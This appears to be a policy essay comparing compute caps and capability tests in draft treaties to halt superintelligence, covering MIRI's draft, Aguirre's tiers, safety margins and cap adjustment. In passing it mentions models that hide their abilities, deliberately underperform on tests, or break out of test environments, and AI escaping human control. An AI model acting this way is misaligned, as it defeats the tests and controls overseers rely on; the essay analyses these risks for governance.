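The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites, a serious flaw in a treaty designed for two countries that distrust each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. If the Council deadlocked, each side would have to rely on its own intelligence services and the threat of attacking a nuclear power. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft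 on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, says that its drafters aren't well versed in international law, and real negotiators would presumably revise the consensus rule first.

### Aguirre's scheme

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes more use of capabilities. In Chapter 8 of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. He wants definitions of prohibited AI to be "as crisp as possible", so he bases them on compute. For the rest, he looks at three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts).

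Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* turn this into five tiers. The developer of a model that is weak in all three properties has no special duties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, so it might need a safety case for some uses. Before training a model that will be strong in two properties, a developer must register it. If the model will be strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training. Aguirre would prohibit any model above a compute cap.

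| | MIRI draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
| Cap on running a model | No fixed number, but inspectors may limit chip speeds | 10^20 operations per second |
| Duties below the cap | Approval of each run from 10^22 | Depend on autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| Research on better methods | Controlled or banned | No general restriction |
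| Who can change the cap | A technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | An international agency |

The speed cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. It restricts systems that training thresholds miss because their ability comes from heavy computation while answering. Aguirre also counts the training of a larger "teacher" model towards the total for any model that learns from it, so developers couldn't use distillation to get under the training cap.

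The two training caps differ by a factor of 1,000. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, then in three years a run at MIRI's cap could produce a model as capable as one trained at Aguirre's cap today. Aguirre's higher cap allows much more useful AI but leaves a much smaller margin for error.

Unlike his cap, his tiers require developers to predict how autonomous and intelligent a model will be, because they need approval before training one that will have all three properties. Autonomy is partly a design choice, but intelligence is hard to predict because developers mostly measure it after training. Today's best agents, which can work alone for hours and match experts at many tasks, arguably have all three properties already. A cautious regulator could assume that every new frontier model will too.

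Aguirre also uses the properties to decide who pays for harm, and this works better. A company whose system has all three would be liable for the harm the system causes, even if the company had been careful. A court can judge after the harm whether the system had the properties, and a company that is unsure about its model has a reason to limit the model's autonomy or range.

### The argument from testing too late

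Scher and colleagues write that they would "prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also calls capability the more direct basis for regulation. Both settle for compute for much the same reason, which runs as follows:

1. Nobody can tell what a model can do until it exists.
2. For some capabilities, that is too late.
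3. A rule against those capabilities must therefore use something visible beforehand, and compute is the best candidate.

Scher and colleagues state the first premise without testing it, and it is only partly true. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's overall prediction error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On one test, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

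Some sudden jumps in AI capability are surprising only because people measured the wrong thing. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of attacks. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Tests of whole attacks would show almost no ability and then a sudden jump, which testers could have predicted by measuring success on each step. This method requires knowing the steps, and nobody has a list of the steps by which a superintelligence would escape human control. Forecasts are therefore least useful for the danger these treaties address.

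The second premise holds for fewer capabilities than its supporters suggest. A developer can usually test on a secure server whether a model can help with biological weapons, then add safeguards before release. Waiting is much riskier with a model that could hide its abilities, speed up AI research inside the company, or break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Aguirre gives another reason in a footnote to *Chapter 8*. Once a company has spent heavily on a system, there will be "enormous pressure to use or deploy it", and people may leak or steal it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

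On the third premise, inspectors can see some things besides compute in advance. The MIRI draft itself provides for checks on training data and methods, and a regulator could also ask whether a developer plans to give a model money or unsupervised internet access. But compute needs expensive chips that are hard to hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also argues that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways for AI to fail. A compute cap limits those too, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee them.

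Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. But that treaty capped explosive yield, not inputs such as uranium or labour. Weapons designers could predict the yield fairly well before a test, and the other side could estimate it afterwards from seismic waves. AI regulators lack comparable ways to predict and verify a model's capabilities. If they had them, negotiators could write a superintelligence treaty around capability.

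### Checks during training and safety margins

A regulator can test a model during training, without having to guess its capabilities beforehand or wait until it is finished. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. In the MIRI draft, inspectors can ask for these copies and pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is a very vague capability threshold inside a compute limit.

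OpenAI wants something similar across successive models. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company asked its rivals on November 30 to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

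Small steps are the most promising answer to the argument from testing too late, because developers test a model that exists but isn't yet dangerous. They have to stop early enough, however. As a rough estimate, the safety margin has to be at least

growth between checks × gains from later improvements × allowance for what tests miss.

Suppose inspectors check a model each time its training compute doubles, so the first factor is 2. Heim and Koessler's range for later improvements is 5 to 20. Even with perfect tests, the margin must therefore be between 10 and 40. If a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, the developer has to stop between 2.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The margin of six in Anthropic's original policy would have been too small. Daily checks would reduce the first factor to almost 1, but they wouldn't affect the others, and a model that deliberately does badly on tests could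 make the factor for test error very large.

This calculation also assumes we know where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows, so they set their compute cap well below the size of models that have seemed safe. This is sensible, but their cap therefore already depends on evidence about capabilities.

### Setting the cap with capability tests

That dependence grows over time because the cap has to fall as training methods improve. The table shows how far it has to fall and how long it would take to reach each new cap with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities.

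| Years after signing | Compute needs fall 3-fold a year | Compute needs fall 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 (2 years) | 10^24 (2 years) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 (8 months) | 10^23 (10 weeks) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 (12 weeks) | 10^22 (1 week) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 (4 weeks) | 10^21 (18 hours) |

By the third year, an unmonitored cluster could finish a prohibited run within a month even at the slower rate. The coalition could also shrink the permitted cluster, but at a threefold annual rate it would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so governments would soon be inspecting people's homes. Scher and colleagues don't want that, so they restrict research.

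But the research rule requires the kind of judgement that the compute cap was meant to avoid. It covers methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need. Many ordinary machine learning papers try to do one or the other, and a researcher may not know how well an idea works until they try it.

Some progress would probably continue anyway, so the coalition would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to decide whether to change its limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar proposal. They reject capability tests as the trigger for a pause but would use a broad set of them to adjust the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

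In a simple version, suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 60 on the tests, and a year later another model scores 60 with 4 × 10^23. The regulator would lower the cap to 4 × 10^23, and perhaps then halve it because the tests are imprecise. The tests only have to show whether developers now need less compute for the same general ability. This is much less demanding than a capability threshold, which requires tests that show whether a model is dangerous.

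Distilled models would complicate this. If the second model had learned from a larger one and needed only 3 × 10^22 operations, the regulator might cut the cap much too far. Aguirre's method would prevent that mistake by also counting the compute used to train the larger model. But if anyone can download the larger model, the low figure is the right one to use, because others can repeat the distillation. Developers would also have a reason to hide efficient methods, since revealing one would lower the cap for everyone.

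Obligations on how companies use compute can also depend directly on a capability score. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. Because the obligation depends on the score itself, nobody would have to guess how much training leads to 205. But a company would learn a new model's score only after training it, which matters less for a duty to set aside compute than for a ban.

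### Objections to the ban and to the proxy

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a ban, the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. On abuse, they reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. That concern applies only if someone can build superintelligence and control it, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely with current methods. The case for the treaty therefore depends mostly on the risk of extinction.

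They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Even a 2% chance would justify strong precautions, but people who think the chance is close to zero, or that superintelligence is decades away, have little reason to accept a ban on research and the possibility of air strikes. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

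Critics of compute as a proxy object that the treaty might not work. Belfield admits that the case for his plans would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Aguirre accepts that compute could become "largely irrelevant", and that governments would then need a regime based on risk or capability. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in the conference version of the MIRI paper, still judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it.

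The draft lets people go on running existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement looks doubtful by late 2026, given METR's findings at Anthropic. A company could obey every limit on training while thousands of copies of a permitted model worked on prohibited research. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on running models, which they expected to be more invasive. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also acknowledges how hard it is to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Inspectors can count chips, but to find prohibited research they would have to know what the models were working on.

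Ending the ban would take judgement as well. The draft suggests non-numerical conditions, such as a record of several years of solving problems in keeping AI under human control, and a consensus among experts that the methods work. Both the United States and China would have to agree to relax the limits, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up its large chip clusters first.
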